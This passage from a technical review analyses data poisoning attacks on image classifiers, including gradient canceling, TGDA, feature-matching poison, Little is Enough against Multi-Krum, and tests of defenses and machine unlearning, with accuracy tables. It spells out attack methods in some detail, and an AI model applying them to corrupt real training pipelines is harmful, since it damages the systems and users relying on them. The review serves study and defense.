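A later experiment suggests that stricter limits could reduce the damage on photographs much further. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested GC against a classifier whose earlier layers stayed fixed. Requiring the poison to stay close to real CIFAR-10 images cut the accuracy drop at a 3% budget from 29.54 to 2.50 points. Staying close to a particular photograph is a much stronger requirement than staying within the pixel range, and a victim that trains only its last layer differs from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Still, the result casts doubt on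 13.73 points as an estimate of the damage that believable images would do.

### The price of a vote

Lu and colleagues tested DPA at a budget of 0.8%, or a few hundred images, because its guarantee covers an attack of that size for about half of the test images. A 3% budget is 1,260 added images, which is enough to put one in each of the 1,200 parts of the training data, so the guarantee could not have covered it.

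The table compares the victim's accuracy without DPA and with DPA using 1,200 parts. The last two columns are the clean accuracies minus the published drops.

| Model on MNIST | Clean, no DPA | Clean, DPA | Poisoned, no DPA | Poisoned, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 91.33% | 84.10% | 86.65% |
| Fully connected network | 98.04% | 94.65% | 95.79% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 95.53% | 96.36% | 93.87% |

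DPA reduces the accuracy drop that GC causes on the convolutional network from 2.77 to 1.66 points. But DPA itself lowers clean accuracy by 3.60 points, more than GC does without the defense, so the poisoned network is more accurate without DPA. The same is true of the fully connected network, while logistic regression gains about 2.5 points from DPA.

Clean accuracy falls because each classifier trains on so little data, only a few dozen digits with 1,200 parts. With 3,000 parts, each trains on 20 or fewer, and the convolutional network's clean accuracy falls to 93.15%, although its drop under attack is slightly smaller, at 1.52 points.

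Lu and colleagues call DPA generally effective and note that the share of the damage it repairs is close to its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote would classify correctly whatever poison was added within the budget. For logistic regression with 3,000 parts, DPA repaired 49% of the damage, with a certified accuracy of 49.23%. The match is looser for the convolutional network, where DPA repaired 40% and 45% of the damage, with certified accuracies of 47.22% and 50.01%.

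Unlike these averages, a certificate holds against every attacker who adds that many images, including one who designs the poison for DPA. GC's poison was aimed at a single model trained on all the data, so its results do not show what an attacker targeting DPA would achieve.

Other defenses also reduce accuracy. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduces RandEigen, which replaces the ordinary average of the gradients during training with one that a corrupted minority can shift only slightly. In a test on MNIST, RandEigen reduced the success rate of gradient matching, used there as a targeted attack, from 87.0% to 3.1%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%. That 1.5-point loss is worthwhile when the attacker wants to change a few chosen predictions, but it is as large as the drop that TGDA, an availability attack, caused on the fully connected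 network.

A victim who finds the poison only after training can try machine unlearning, which adjusts the trained model to remove the poison's influence without starting again. Pawelczyk, Di, Lu, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models, using availability attacks among others. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a relatively large computing budget.

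### When the victim uses another model

In 2022 Lu and colleagues also used TGDA to make poison against one model, the surrogate, and trained a different model on it. Each row of the table is for one surrogate, and the entries are accuracy drops on MNIST at a 3% budget.

| Poison made on | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
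| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

Poison made for the convolutional network did almost as much damage to the fully connected network as poison made for that network, and it did more damage to logistic regression than poison made for logistic regression. Poison made for the other two models transferred much less well, although the fully connected network's poison still did more than half as much damage to the convolutional network as a direct attack.

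An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model would therefore do best to use the convolutional network as a surrogate, although it takes far longer to attack than the other two. The drop of 3.22 points is further evidence that TGDA does not find the strongest poison, even for a model with a simple loss. Lu and colleagues do not explain why the convolutional network's poison transfers so well. Perhaps poison that works on the most resistant of the three models has to rely on features that all of them use.

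This is one experiment with three small models and one dataset, and the attacker still had the victim's clean training images. The 2023 tables have no comparable results for gradient canceling (GC). GC's target parameters are weights for one architecture, so an attacker has to choose the architecture before making the poison.

Quantizing a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, may reduce the damage. *On the Robustness of Neural Networks Quantization against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested existing poison on quantized models and found that it transferred poorly and was often largely ineffective.

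Attacks that perturb the victim's existing images transfer far more reliably. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) tested one such attack on five further architectures, including a DenseNet and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The victims used adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to raise its loss, and none exceeded 35.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10. As with other unlearnable examples, we can infer little from this result about attacks that add 3% poisoned data to an intact training set.

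### What the attacker has to know

TGDA and GC both assume that the attacker knows the clean training data and the victim's architecture and training procedure. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this much knowledge may not always be realistic.

Someone who posts images on the web usually doesn't know what else a scraper will collect. They could use a sample of similar images to estimate the clean gradient that GC needs, but errors in the estimate would leave part of the real gradient uncanceled. The 2023 tests don't measure the effect of such errors, because the attacker in those tests has the full clean set.

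The 2023 tests also make a less visible assumption, that every victim starts from the same weights because they share a random seed. This is reasonable for ranking attacks, but it may make GC look more effective than it would be with other seeds. GC's poison is designed to cancel the clean gradient at one weight vector near one trained network. Networks trained from different seeds usually have very different weights even when they are equally accurate, and reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing its predictions.

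If the attacker's clean model also started from the shared seed, the victim begins training from the same weights and may pass close to the target. A victim with another seed might end up far from it, but the poison could still do damage, since victims at a 3% budget don't reach the target anyway. For logistic regression the seed should matter little, because the loss has no separate minima where training could end up.

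Retraining on the same poison from ten different seeds would show how much of GC's damage depends on the starting weights. The three TGDA runs in 2022 varied little, but they don't show this for GC, which depends on a particular weight vector. Bouaziz and colleagues used a new model initialization, new starting poison and a new data split in every run, and they tested small vision transformers as well as a convolutional network. Unlike GC, their attack imitates malicious gradients instead of aiming at fixed target parameters.

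## Poisoning classifiers built on pretrained features, from 2024

Many developers no longer train a whole image classifier. They take a network that someone else has trained, keep its weights fixed, and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each image into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. They then train only a small linear classifier, the head, on those features. In 2024, Lu and colleagues adapted TGDA and gradient canceling (GC) to attack the head.

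They assume that the extractor is trustworthy and that the attacker can only add images to the head's training set. The attacker knows the clean data, the training procedure and the extractor's weights. Knowing the weights is a less demanding assumption here than in the earlier tests, because developers often use publicly available extractors that an attacker can also download.

Most of the extractors were trained with contrastive learning, which makes two altered copies of each picture, pulls their features together, and pushes the features of different pictures apart. This needs no labels, so the developer uses labels only to train the head.

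### A linear model behind a deep network

A linear head trained with cross-entropy is logistic regression on the extractor's features. For a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten classes, the head has 5,130 weights, compared with about eleven million in the whole network. The head's loss is convex, so if GC cancels the gradient at its target weights, training ends at those weights or at others with an equally low loss. This isn't guaranteed when the full network is trained, because its loss is not convex.

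Suya and colleagues also used pretrained features for their data on dogs and fish, but their attacker could insert any feature vector. Lu and colleagues require the attacker to supply images. The victim's training problem is convex, but the attacker's search isn't, because every poisoned image has to pass through a deep network.

### Optimizing the images directly

Lu's group uses the term "input-space attack" for an attack that changes pixels directly. In their version of TGDA, the attacker estimates only how the head responds to the poison, so the second derivatives cover thousands of weights instead of millions. In their version of GC, the attacker corrupts only the head's weights and cancels only the head's gradient. In both attacks, gradients pass back through the extractor to the pixels, but the extractor's weights stay fixed.

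Lu and colleagues tested two situations. In the first, a ResNet-18 extractor learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels, and the victim then trained the head on the same images with labels. The clean accuracy was 89.71%. In the second, known as transfer learning, a ResNet-50 extractor learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and the victim trained a head for CIFAR-10 on its 2,048 features. The clean accuracy was 93.03%.

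Each attack was run first without restrictions, then with pixels clipped to the range of the clean images and a penalty on the squared distance between each poisoned image and the clean image it started from. The table gives the accuracy drops in percentage points. A 3% budget is 1,500 images.

| Attack | Limits on images | Same data, 3% | Same data, 10% | Same data, 100% | New data, 3% | New data, 10% | New data, 100% |
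|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGDA | None | 4.28 | 5.45 | 19.33 | 5.19 | 6.06 | 20.10 |
| TGDA | Both | 2.19 | 2.26 | 11.05 | 3.32 | 3.59 | 13.06 |
| GC | None | 29.54 | 36.06 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 40.19 | 43.55 |
| GC | Both | 2.50 | 2.66 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 5.59 | 16.98 |

At a 3% budget, unconstrained GC lowered accuracy more than twice as much as it had for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, where the drop was 13.73 points. At a 10% budget on the same data, it came within half a point of the target's drop of 36.56 points.

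But the unrestricted poison looked like noise. At a 3% budget, its values were about 100 times as large as those of clean images on the same data, and 290 times as large in transfer learning. Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, they were 5 and 14 times as large, respectively. A range check would catch the poison in all of these cases.

The limits also removed nearly all of GC's lead over TGDA, leaving a gap of 0.31 points, or about 31 test images, at a 3% budget on the same data. Clipping had weakened GC less in 2023, so Lu and colleagues conclude that believable poison is much harder to make for a fixed extractor than for a network trained end to end. But the 2023 tests used MNIST and had no penalty for differing from the source image.

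### Choosing the features first

Since GC with limits is a hard optimization problem, Lu and colleagues split it into three stages and called the result a feature-targeted attack:

1. The attacker uses GradPC to find bad weights for the head.
2. The attacker treats the clean features as the dataset and runs GC on feature vectors, without involving any images.
3. The attacker looks for images that resemble clean ones and have the poisoned vectors as their features.

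The second stage did almost as much damage as the target weights. With a 3% budget, a head trained on the clean and poisoned features lost 36.61 points of accuracy on the same data, compared with 36.71 for the target weights. In transfer learning, the losses were 43.02 and 43.50 points. The poisoned features were only slightly larger than genuine ones. On whole networks with the same budget, GC had done at most 63% of the target's damage.

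The attacker has to publish images, not feature vectors, so the attack depends on the third stage, which turns the features back into images. Lu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

Decoder inversion trains a second network, the decoder, to redraw an image from its features. A plain decoder gave poor pictures. Adding skip connections, which carry the extractor's intermediate results straight to the decoder, made the pictures excellent, but those results come from the clean source image. The decoder therefore mostly redrew that image, and the poisoned features had little influence on the output. The squared distance between the features the attacker wanted and those the images produced was still about 150.

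Feature matching optimizes the pixels instead. It adapts feature collision, a targeted attack from 2018. For each poisoned vector, the attacker searches the training set for the image with the closest features and starts from there. The attacker then repeats two moves 2,000 times. One changes the pixels so that the image's features move toward the poisoned vector. The other pulls the pixels back toward the source image:

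new image = (image + ηβ × source) / (1 + ηβ)

The step size η starts at 0.1, and β sets the strength of the pull back to the source. Each pull covers about 2.4% of the distance to the source when β = 0.25 but only about 0.5% when β = 0.05, so the image can drift much farther with the smaller β.

Each poisoned image takes the label of its new source, which may differ from the label the vector had in the second stage. A point's gradient depends on its label, so changing the label can spoil the cancellation even when the features match exactly. Lu and colleagues do not measure how much this weakens the attack.

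The next table gives the accuracy drops for the feature-targeted attacks. The first row is for the second stage alone and gives the drop that perfect inversion would achieve.

| Method | Same data, 3% | Same data, 10% | Same data, 100% | New data, 3% | New data, 10% | New data, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features, no images | 36.61 | 36.68 | 37.56 | 43.02 | 43.02 | 43.02 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.22 | 5.10 | 17.46 | 5.11 | 6.07 | 18.97 |
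| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.30 | 7.38 | 20.54 | 21.53 | 27.99 | 42.34 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.1 | 12.44 | 13.15 | 24.57 | 33.45 | 35.29 | 43.40 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.05 | 14.37 | 15.42 | 26.52 | – | – | – |

On the same data with 3% poison, feature matching with β = 0.25 lowered accuracy by 6.30 points, two and a half times as much as GC with limits, and kept the images in the normal range. A smaller β more than doubled the drop, but the images then had values 3 to 5.5 times the normal size, and a person could easily pick them out. The 6.30-point drop is therefore the one to compare with other believable poison.

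Lu and colleagues are surprised that inversion is so hard, because research on adversarial examples has shown that tiny changes to an image can greatly change its features. But those attacks only have to move the features across some decision boundary, which they can do in many directions. Inversion has to match a particular vector of 512 numbers, and some vectors may not correspond to any image. For example, a standard ResNet's features are averages of non-negative values, so no image produces a vector with a negative entry, and the second stage as described doesn't rule out such vectors.

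### Transfer learning and a simple filter

Feature matching looks far stronger in transfer learning, but much of its effect depended on poisoned images with abnormally large values. At a 3% budget with β = 0.25, it lowered accuracy by 21.53 points. When Lu and colleagues removed 181 such images from the 1,500 before training, the drop shrank to 7.21 points. With β = 0.1, they removed 274 images, and the drop shrank from 33.45 points to 6.65. The weaker pull toward the source (β = 0.1) therefore did more damage than the stronger one before filtering but slightly less after it.

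They repeated the transfer test with other extractors and datasets. The table gives the drops at a 3% budget, with the outliers removed for feature matching. The vision transformer was also pretrained on ImageNet, while CLIP was trained to match images with captions. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. PatchCamelyon contains microscope images of lymph nodes, which the victim classifies by whether they show cancer that has spread.

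| Extractor | Victim's data | Clean accuracy | GC, no limits | GC, both limits | Feature matching, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 39.35 | 4.40 | 7.21 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 98.90% | 40.12 | 4.28 | 6.33 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 92.30% | 41.20 | 4.39 | 7.05 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 79.90% | 36.78 | 3.29 | 6.69 |
| ResNet-50 | PatchCamelyon | 79.12% | 49.05 | 11.03 | 15.33 |

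On the four CIFAR rows, the filtered attack lowers accuracy by 6 to 8 points with every extractor. The vision transformer, the most accurate model, has the largest relative increase in errors, from 110 to 743 in 10,000 test images.

Lu and colleagues suggest that transfer learning is more vulnerable because the victim's images differ from those the extractor learned from, and that the PatchCamelyon cancer images are the most vulnerable because they differ the most. Other differences could explain part of this. The ImageNet extractor is larger than the ResNet-18 and has four times as many features. The PatchCamelyon test used only 5,000 training images and two classes, and both small training sets and two-class tasks made earlier attacks look stronger. The unrestricted attack left that victim with about 30% accuracy, so reversing its answers would have given about 70%.

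A fixed extractor also protects against attacks that alter every training image, because it can't learn to rely on the added noise. With error-minimizing noise on all of CIFAR-10, the head's accuracy fell by 7.55 points on the same data and 7.88 in transfer learning, compared with about 75 points for networks trained from scratch. When the victim fine-tuned all the pretrained weights, the drops were 26.43 and 29.04 points. With the extractor fixed, altering all 50,000 images did little more damage than adding 1,500 images made by feature matching.

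### Gradient canceling as a test of unlearning

A developer who finds poison in the training data of a small classifier head can retrain the head on the clean data with little computation. Retraining a whole network takes much more, which makes machine unlearning attractive. In their tests of unlearning, Pawelczyk and colleagues used GC as the availability attack, but only on images. They also used a targeted attack, a backdoor attack, and a harmless poison made with random noise, which they used to check whether a model still depends on the deleted points.

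Pawelczyk and colleagues trained the victim, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They ran GC for 1,000 epochs with no limit on the pixels, which they concede may be unrealistic, to give the unlearning methods the strongest possible effect to remove. Making the poison took about a week, compared with half an hour for the targeted attack.

As printed, their objective adds the average clean gradient to the average poison gradient without multiplying the latter by the budget. Following it literally would produce poison designed for a training set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned images. The omission is probably a notation error, because the poison did a lot of damage at small budgets.

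A model retrained without the poison reached 89.24% accuracy. With 750, 1,000 and 1,250 poisoned images, or 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% of the clean set, accuracy fell to 81.67%, 77.20% and 69.62%, which are drops of 7.57, 12.04 and 19.62 points. The drop at 2.5% is larger than the one in 2023, when GC lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.73 points with 3% poison. However, the ResNet-18 had a higher accuracy without poison, 94.95%, and the target weights were different, so the gap doesn't show that either attack was better optimized.

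The unlearning methods received a complete list of the poisoned images and could use up to 10% of the original training computation. They work as follows:

- Continued training takes further gradient steps on the clean data only. A noisy version adds random noise to each step.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on clean data and to disagree with it on the poison.
- CFk continues training only the last few layers, here three, and EUk retrains those layers from scratch.
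- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the poison. NegGrad+ does this while also lowering the loss on clean data.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter much more for the poison than for the rest of the data.

The table gives test accuracy after ten epochs of unlearning, averaged over eight runs. It has no figures for SSD, which was tested on other kinds of poison.

| Model | 1.5% poison | 2% poison | 2.5% poison |
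|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Continued training | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| EUk | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |

Against availability attacks, continued training, the simplest method, restored 80% to 87% of the lost accuracy and ended 1.5 to 2.6 points below retraining. SCRUB restored between half and three quarters, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it "completely fails" against these attacks. The paper's title fairly summarizes only the targeted and random-noise results, where continued training mostly left the poison's influence in place.

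CFk and EUk made the model worse than it was before unlearning. Both leave the poisoned earlier layers unchanged, and the features from those layers may be a poor basis for new final layers. EUk may also have needed more training, since its accuracy at the smallest budget rose from 29.31% after two epochs to 49.90% after ten. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The table's column heading also lists the noisy version of continued training at 10%, but the caption doesn't.

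The published table lists a separate retrained accuracy for each length of unlearning, from 87.04% for two epochs to 89.24% for ten. If these figures come from new models trained for just that many epochs, retraining beat every unlearning method for the same computation. But reaching 87% in two epochs would be unusually fast for a network that starts from random weights.

### Why continued training leaves something behind

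Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why unlearning falls short and test both on simple models with a single optimal set of weights. One is that poison moves a model farther than ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the method is allowed. To test this, they train ten-class logistic regression on features from a clean ResNet-18, which is the same kind of victim as a pretrained extractor with a new head. Removing 384 poisoned points moved the trained weights much farther than removing 384 random clean points.

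The other reason is that poison moves the weights in directions the clean data hardly affect. They tested this with least-squares regression on 10,000 synthetic examples, each with 1,000 features. Only the first 50 carried real information, and the others were about a hundredth of their size. After they added 1,000 points made by GC, the steps of continued training were almost perpendicular to the direction back to the clean model. When they instead removed 3,200 ordinary examples, chosen so that the weights had to move equally far, the steps pointed much closer to the right direction.

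For example, suppose a model has two weights, one for a feature with a typical size of 1 and one for a feature with a typical size of 0.01. The poison has moved both weights by 1. In least squares, each step of continued training removes a fraction of a weight's error proportional to the squared size of its feature. If a step removes 10% of the first weight's error, it removes 0.001% of the second's. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the first weight's error remains, compared with 99.95% of the second's.

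But the second weight has little effect on predictions for clean data, because it multiplies a very small number. A model can therefore recover most of its accuracy while its weights stay far from those of a clean model. This may be why continued training worked fairly well against GC, which Pawelczyk and colleagues judged only by test accuracy, but poorly against poison aimed at particular images.

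Later work on unlearning has mostly kept the idea of testing with poisoned data but changed the poison. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, used label flipping on 2,500 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with a ResNet-18. A method that pushes many weights to zero best balanced accuracy and forgetting, while another, PGU, could not maintain accuracy with 5,000 flipped labels. Flipped labels are an easier test than GC's poison because they barely harm a deep network. *Position* (2026), an essay on the loose use of the word "unlearning" for language models, describes the poisoning tests as especially informative because poison changes a model's behavior without the model having to repeat any training text.

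GC has also become a baseline for new availability attacks, such as the one in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). A metagradient is the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to choices made before training, such as the contents of the dataset. The 2017 back-gradient attack computed the same kind of derivative.

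## Turning malicious gradients into training images, from 2024

TGDA and GC create the poisoned data before the victim starts training, but some attackers can take part in the training. In distributed training, many computers, called workers, each compute a gradient on their own data and send it to a central server, which averages the gradients and updates the model. Federated learning often works this way so that participants can keep their data private.

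In a gradient attack, someone who controls a worker sends an arbitrary vector instead of a real gradient. Researchers call such workers Byzantine, after a 1982 problem in distributed computing. If the server takes a plain average, one Byzantine worker can control the result. Suppose nine honest workers send a gradient of 1 for some weight, and the attacker wants the average to be −1. The ten messages have to add up to −10, so the attacker sends −19. The server then moves the weight in the wrong direction, and the attacker can do the same at every step.

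Robust averaging rules are designed to prevent this. Multi-Krum, for example, scores each message by its squared distances to its nearest neighbors and averages only the messages with the lowest scores.

An attacker who contributes images has less freedom, because the victim computes the gradients. The attacker can only cause gradients that some image and label would produce. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, while even a small network can have more than a million weights, so most gradient vectors don't correspond to any image and label.

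### Equivalence in convex problems

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that this restriction doesn't matter in a convex setting. They studied a form of federated learning in which each user trains a local model, and a penalty keeps the local models close to a shared global model. One user is an attacker who wants the global model to have particular weights.

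According to their theorem, gradients that settle down to a fixed vector can drive the global model to a target if and only if some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a learning method that recovers a user's preferred model when the user supplies enough honest data. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. The attacker turns gradients into data as follows:

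1. The attacker finds the vector at which the gradient attack settles.
2. The attacker finds a local model that pulls the global model with exactly that gradient. If the penalty is the squared distance between the models, the pull grows with the distance, so such a local model always exists.
3. The attacker labels many inputs with this local model and submits them as their own data. Training recovers the local model, which then exerts the required pull.

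With the squared penalty, the global model is the average of the local models. If ten honest users' weights stay at 0 and the attacker wants a global weight of 5, the attacker's local weight must be 55.

In linear regression, a single data point is enough, and the attacker can build it like the least-squares poison described earlier. The point's features grow in proportion to the number of users, so an outlier check could catch it. The attacker could avoid this by using many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

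Farhadkhani and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier on MNIST. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the global model to classify every digit as the next one up. The attack succeeded with 2,000 images, 3.3% of the number the honest users held. These images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an equally effective attack within the range needed far more images.

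This result is less alarming than the small number of images suggests, because the 2,000 images only had to determine the attacker's own local model, which counts as much in the average as any honest user's. In a pooled training set, they would have had to offset the gradients of 60,000 clean images. The gradient attack failed when Farhadkhani and colleagues used a penalty that caps each user's influence.

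The theorem also sets no limit on how much data the attacker needs, and it doesn't cover whole deep networks. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a user's preferred weights are not well defined in a deep network, since reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Their theory applies to the last layer of a network with fixed earlier layers if the attacker can make inputs with any required features. Lu and colleagues found this hard when they tried to turn poisoned features into images.

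### Making images that reproduce a gradient

Bouaziz and colleagues asked whether data poisoning could match gradient attacks on whole deep networks. To make the comparison fair, they gave the poisoning attacker the same access as a gradient attacker. The attacker knows the optimizer and the averaging rule, and at every training step sees the current weights and adds poisoned images to the batch. Because the attacker can't see the clean images in the batch, it estimates their gradient from an auxiliary set of similar images.

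Each training step goes as follows:

1. The attacker computes the gradients of the auxiliary images at the current weights.
2. The attacker uses them to choose a harmful gradient.
3. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one, clipping the pixels to the allowed range after every change.
4. The victim trains on the clean and poisoned images together, and the attacker starts again from the new weights.

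The third step adapts gradient inversion, a privacy attack that reconstructs a participant's images from the gradients they share. In the privacy attack, an exact solution always exists because real images produced the gradients, but there may be no image that produces the harmful gradient, in which case the poisoner can only approximate it. Gradient matching, the targeted attack from Geiping's *Witches' Brew* (2020), also fits poison to a chosen gradient, but does so only once, before the victim trains.

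Bouaziz and colleagues adapted three gradient attacks:

| Attack | Intended effect | Quantity the poisoned images minimize |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | The batch's average gradient points opposite to the clean one | The cosine similarity between the two |
| Orthogonal gradient | The batch's average gradient is perpendicular to the clean one, so training stalls | The square of that cosine similarity |
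| Little is Enough | Every entry of the poison's gradient lies z standard deviations below the clean average | The squared distance from that gradient |

Little is Enough exploits the variation among clean gradients. Suppose the clean gradients for one weight average 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. If poison makes up 1% of the batch, its gradient has to be −1.98 to bring the batch average to zero. That is 99 times the size of the clean average, but only two standard deviations below it. Many clean images have gradients of that size, so a rule that discards outliers may keep the poison.

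The attacker chooses the z that moves the server's average the most. Under plain averaging, a larger z always moves the average more, so the published formula has no maximum. The code presumably caps z.

The main results use valid images, with pixel values from 0 to 255, and the attacker can choose any of the ten labels. Bouaziz and colleagues also tried the attack without pixel limits and with images that had to stay close to a real one. As printed, the closeness limit caps the sum of the changes to all 3,072 pixel values at 32/255, which allows almost no change, so they may have meant a limit on each value.

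### Results on CIFAR-10

The main victim was a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, trained for 50 epochs at the learning rate that worked best without poison. The poison made up between 1% and 48% of every batch. The victim used either stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, or Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

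When the attacker could send gradients directly and the victim used plain averaging, all three attacks reduced accuracy to about 10% (chance level) under both optimizers, even with a 1% share.

The poisoned images did less damage. With SGD and a 1% share, the Little is Enough attack made training diverge in three of four runs, using only valid images. Gradient ascent and the orthogonal gradient at most slowed training slightly. With Adam, no attack made the convolutional network unusable. The table gives the network's best validation accuracy with Adam and the epoch in which the network reached it.

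| Poison share | Gradient ascent | Orthogonal gradient | Little is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) | 67.1% (epoch 4) |
| 1% | 66.4% (epoch 5) | 66.4% (epoch 5) | 66.3% (epoch 6) |
| 5% | 66.5% (epoch 7) | 65.3% (epoch 7) | 66.3% (epoch 7) |
| 10% | 63.6% (epoch 19) | 63.9% (epoch 14) | 65.7% (epoch 10) |
| 20% | 61.2% (epoch 34) | 62.5% (epoch 17) | 62.1% (epoch 22) |

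Bouaziz and colleagues explain that Adam normalizes the gradients, which prevents the abrupt divergence seen with SGD. But normalization can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient attacks also ruined networks trained with Adam. The images probably reproduced the harmful gradients only roughly.

Bouaziz and colleagues also tested Multi-Krum, combined with SGD and set to tolerate 10% malicious messages. With a 5% share, Little is Enough got past this defense and drastically reduced accuracy. Multi-Krum kept 91% of the Little is Enough images, compared with 0.02% for gradient ascent and 0.03% for the orthogonal gradient. It also kept 92% of the Little is Enough images at a 1% share, but the researchers warn that getting past the filter doesn't guarantee damage.

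The attacks also worked on a small vision transformer trained with Adam, but less well and only with more poison. There, Little is Enough only slowed training, while the other two attacks made the model unusable at high shares of poison. On the convolutional network, stricter limits on the images reduced the damage.

### How far the 1% claim holds

The abstract claims that 1% poisoned points can reduce a network to random guessing, based on three diverging runs of one small network trained with SGD. The final weights were useless, but Bouaziz and colleagues found that stopping early limited the damage, so a victim who keeps the weights with the best validation accuracy loses less. Divergence is also easy to notice, and the victim could then return to an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate.

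Bouaziz and colleagues also claim to be the first to reduce a neural network to chance accuracy through data poisoning. Feng and colleagues had already brought MNIST classifiers below chance by altering every training image, so the claim can hold only for attacks that poison a minority of the data. The published version, from December 2025, notes that a 2023 attack by Liu, Backes and Zhang needed at least 80% poison and did less damage than gradient attacks. Their paper describes the 2022 attack by Lu and colleagues as lowering accuracy only slightly. It doesn't discuss GC, but GC doesn't contradict the claim, since it left a ResNet-18 with about 81% accuracy at a 3% budget.

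The paper also doesn't discuss a closer precedent, *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). That attack targets models that keep learning from a stream of new data, and adapts the poison to the model's current weights. It prepares the model so that a later training step on one particular batch, called the trigger batch, does the damage.

A training step on a batch lowers the validation loss only if the batch gradient and the validation gradient point in broadly the same direction. During preparation, the attacker perturbs the incoming images so that accuracy stays stable while the dot product of these gradients falls. Eventually, an ordinary training step on the trigger batch raises the validation loss.

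In their test on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained normally for 40 epochs and then on perturbed images for two. Its accuracy stayed at 82.09%, but one step on a trigger batch of clean images then lowered it to 27.66%. Without the two perturbed epochs, a single poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. The perturbed images made up about 4.76% of all the images the model had trained on, counting repeats, although the attacker had to control every image during those two epochs. The final accuracy was still above chance, so the claim by Bouaziz and colleagues holds in a narrow form. But poison that adapts to the victim's current weights was not new.

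### The comparison with TGDA and GC

We can't compare the 1% result with the accuracy drops for TGDA and GC at a 3% budget, because the attackers have different powers. TGDA and GC produce one fixed set of images, which the victim sees again in every epoch, while Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker makes new images at every step. With a 1% share and 50 epochs of training, that attacker could supply about half as many different images as the clean training set contains.

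The attacker also sees the weights the images are meant for. GC targets a single weight vector where training can settle, but an attack that makes training diverge doesn't need one. The victim networks also differ, since Bouaziz and colleagues' convolutional network was far less accurate without poison than Lu and colleagues' ResNet-18.

The result shows that a very small share of valid images in each batch can produce gradients strong enough to ruin a network trained with SGD, at least when the attacker knows the current weights. Small poisoning budgets can therefore be harmful in some settings, even though TGDA and GC are weak at such budgets. The closest settings to this attack are models that learn continuously from user data and models whose weights the server shares with participants.

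To poison a dataset collected in advance, the attacker would have to make all the images before knowing the victim's starting weights or the order of the batches. An image whose gradient is harmful at one step may be harmless a thousand steps later. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether all the poisoned images from a successful attack would also harm a new network trained on them and the clean data. They call their assumptions "an impractical threat model for now" and suggest that future work limit how often the attacker can intervene.

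### Follow-ups in 2025

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) found that gradient attacks harm generalization to new data more than data poisoning does when the server uses robust averaging. If f of n workers are malicious, the bound for data poisoning depends on f/(n − f). The bound for arbitrary gradients depends on √κ, where κ measures how far the malicious workers can distort the robust average. With one malicious worker in 100, f/(n − f) is about 0.01. If κ is also 0.01, √κ is 0.1.

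The paper concludes that weak poisoning attacks can't be the only reason gradient attacks do more harm in experiments. This doesn't contradict Farhadkhani and colleagues, whose theorem is about which weights an attacker can reach with unlimited data.

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) restricts the attacker much further. The attacker can't change or add images and can only change some of the labels, choosing new ones in every round of training.

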